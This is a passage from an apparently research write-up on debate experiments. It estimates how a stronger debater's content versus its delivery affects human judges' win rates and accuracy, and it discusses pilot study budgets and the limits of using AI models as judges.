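| Finder | Deliverer | Win rate when right | Win rate when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Weak | Strong | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| Strong | Weak | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
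| Strong | Strong | 76% | 50% | 26 points |

The weak version averages exactly 50%, so the built-in test shows no problem. The strong version averages 63%, a lead of 13 points. By the usual two-by-two averages, 7.5 of those points come from content and 5.5 from delivery. That 2-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4 points, so the study can't show which contributed more.

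The effects on accuracy are much easier to tell apart. The strong finder's content adds 12.5 points on right sides and 2.5 on wrong ones, so discrimination rises by 10 points, with an interval from 4 to 16. Judge accuracy rises by half as much, from 58% to 63%. The strong delivery adds 5.5 points on both sides and leaves discrimination unchanged, with an interval from −6 to 6. That interval lies within the 8.6-point limit, so the delivery counts as rhetorical in this study. The two changes in discrimination differ by 10 points, with an interval from about 2 to 18.

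The strong version still leads by 9 points (3.5 to 14.5) in plain style and by 11 points (5.5 to 16.5) under the claim cap. The drop from 13 points to 9 in plain style could mean that some of the lead came from delivery, but the interval for the drop runs from −2 to 10, so it could also be chance.

Experts rate the lists for right answers 3.5 out of 5 on average and those for wrong answers 2.9, so their ratings contain some information about which answers are right. They rate the strong finder's lists 0.5 points higher than the weak finder's for right answers, and 0.1 points higher for wrong answers. On the open questions, the strong finder's content adds 7 points to the win rate (0.3 to 13.7), and experts rate it 0.3 points higher.

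The stronger version has both better arguments and better rhetoric, but only the arguments made the judges more accurate. There is good evidence that accuracy improved, though the gain could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. On the open questions, the ratings make it plausible that better reasons explain the extra wins, but they can't show that judges reached better conclusions.

The accuracy figures also apply only to debates against the weak version. By the Elo formula, judges should reach about 70% accuracy when two strong copies debate each other, compared with 58% for two weak ones. That prediction assumes skill against one opponent carries over to another, so a few hundred such debates would be worth running to check it.

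### A version for a small budget

With about $900 for judges' base pay, an experimenter could compare the strong and weak versions on right and wrong sides of 60 questions, using 150 people and 1,200 judgements. This smaller study leaves out the argument swap, both extra arms, the open questions and the expert ratings. It would probably detect a 9-point lead in win rate, but a change in discrimination would have to be about 18 points to have the same chance of being detected. The experimenter also couldn't tell whether content or delivery caused any difference.

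Significant results from a small study also tend to overstate the effect. If the true change in discrimination is 8.6 points, this study has about a 27% chance of a significant result, and only an estimate of at least 12.4 points would be significant. The experimenter should therefore report the whole interval and treat the study as a pilot.

Running the full set of conditions with AI judges would cost much less. AI judges are useful for testing the materials and finding large effects. In the detective debates, for instance, rewrites chosen with the help of AI judges shifted people's verdicts in the same direction. But they can't replace people for the main question, because debate can affect AI judges and people differently, as it did in Carro and colleagues' study.

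*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that extra questions can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between judges, so an experimenter who uses AI judges still needs several different models. Each debate should also go to a judge with no memory of the other debates. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found that ratings by Gemini 2.5 Flash depended on the previous item in a batch, and ratings by GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 depended on the previous three items.
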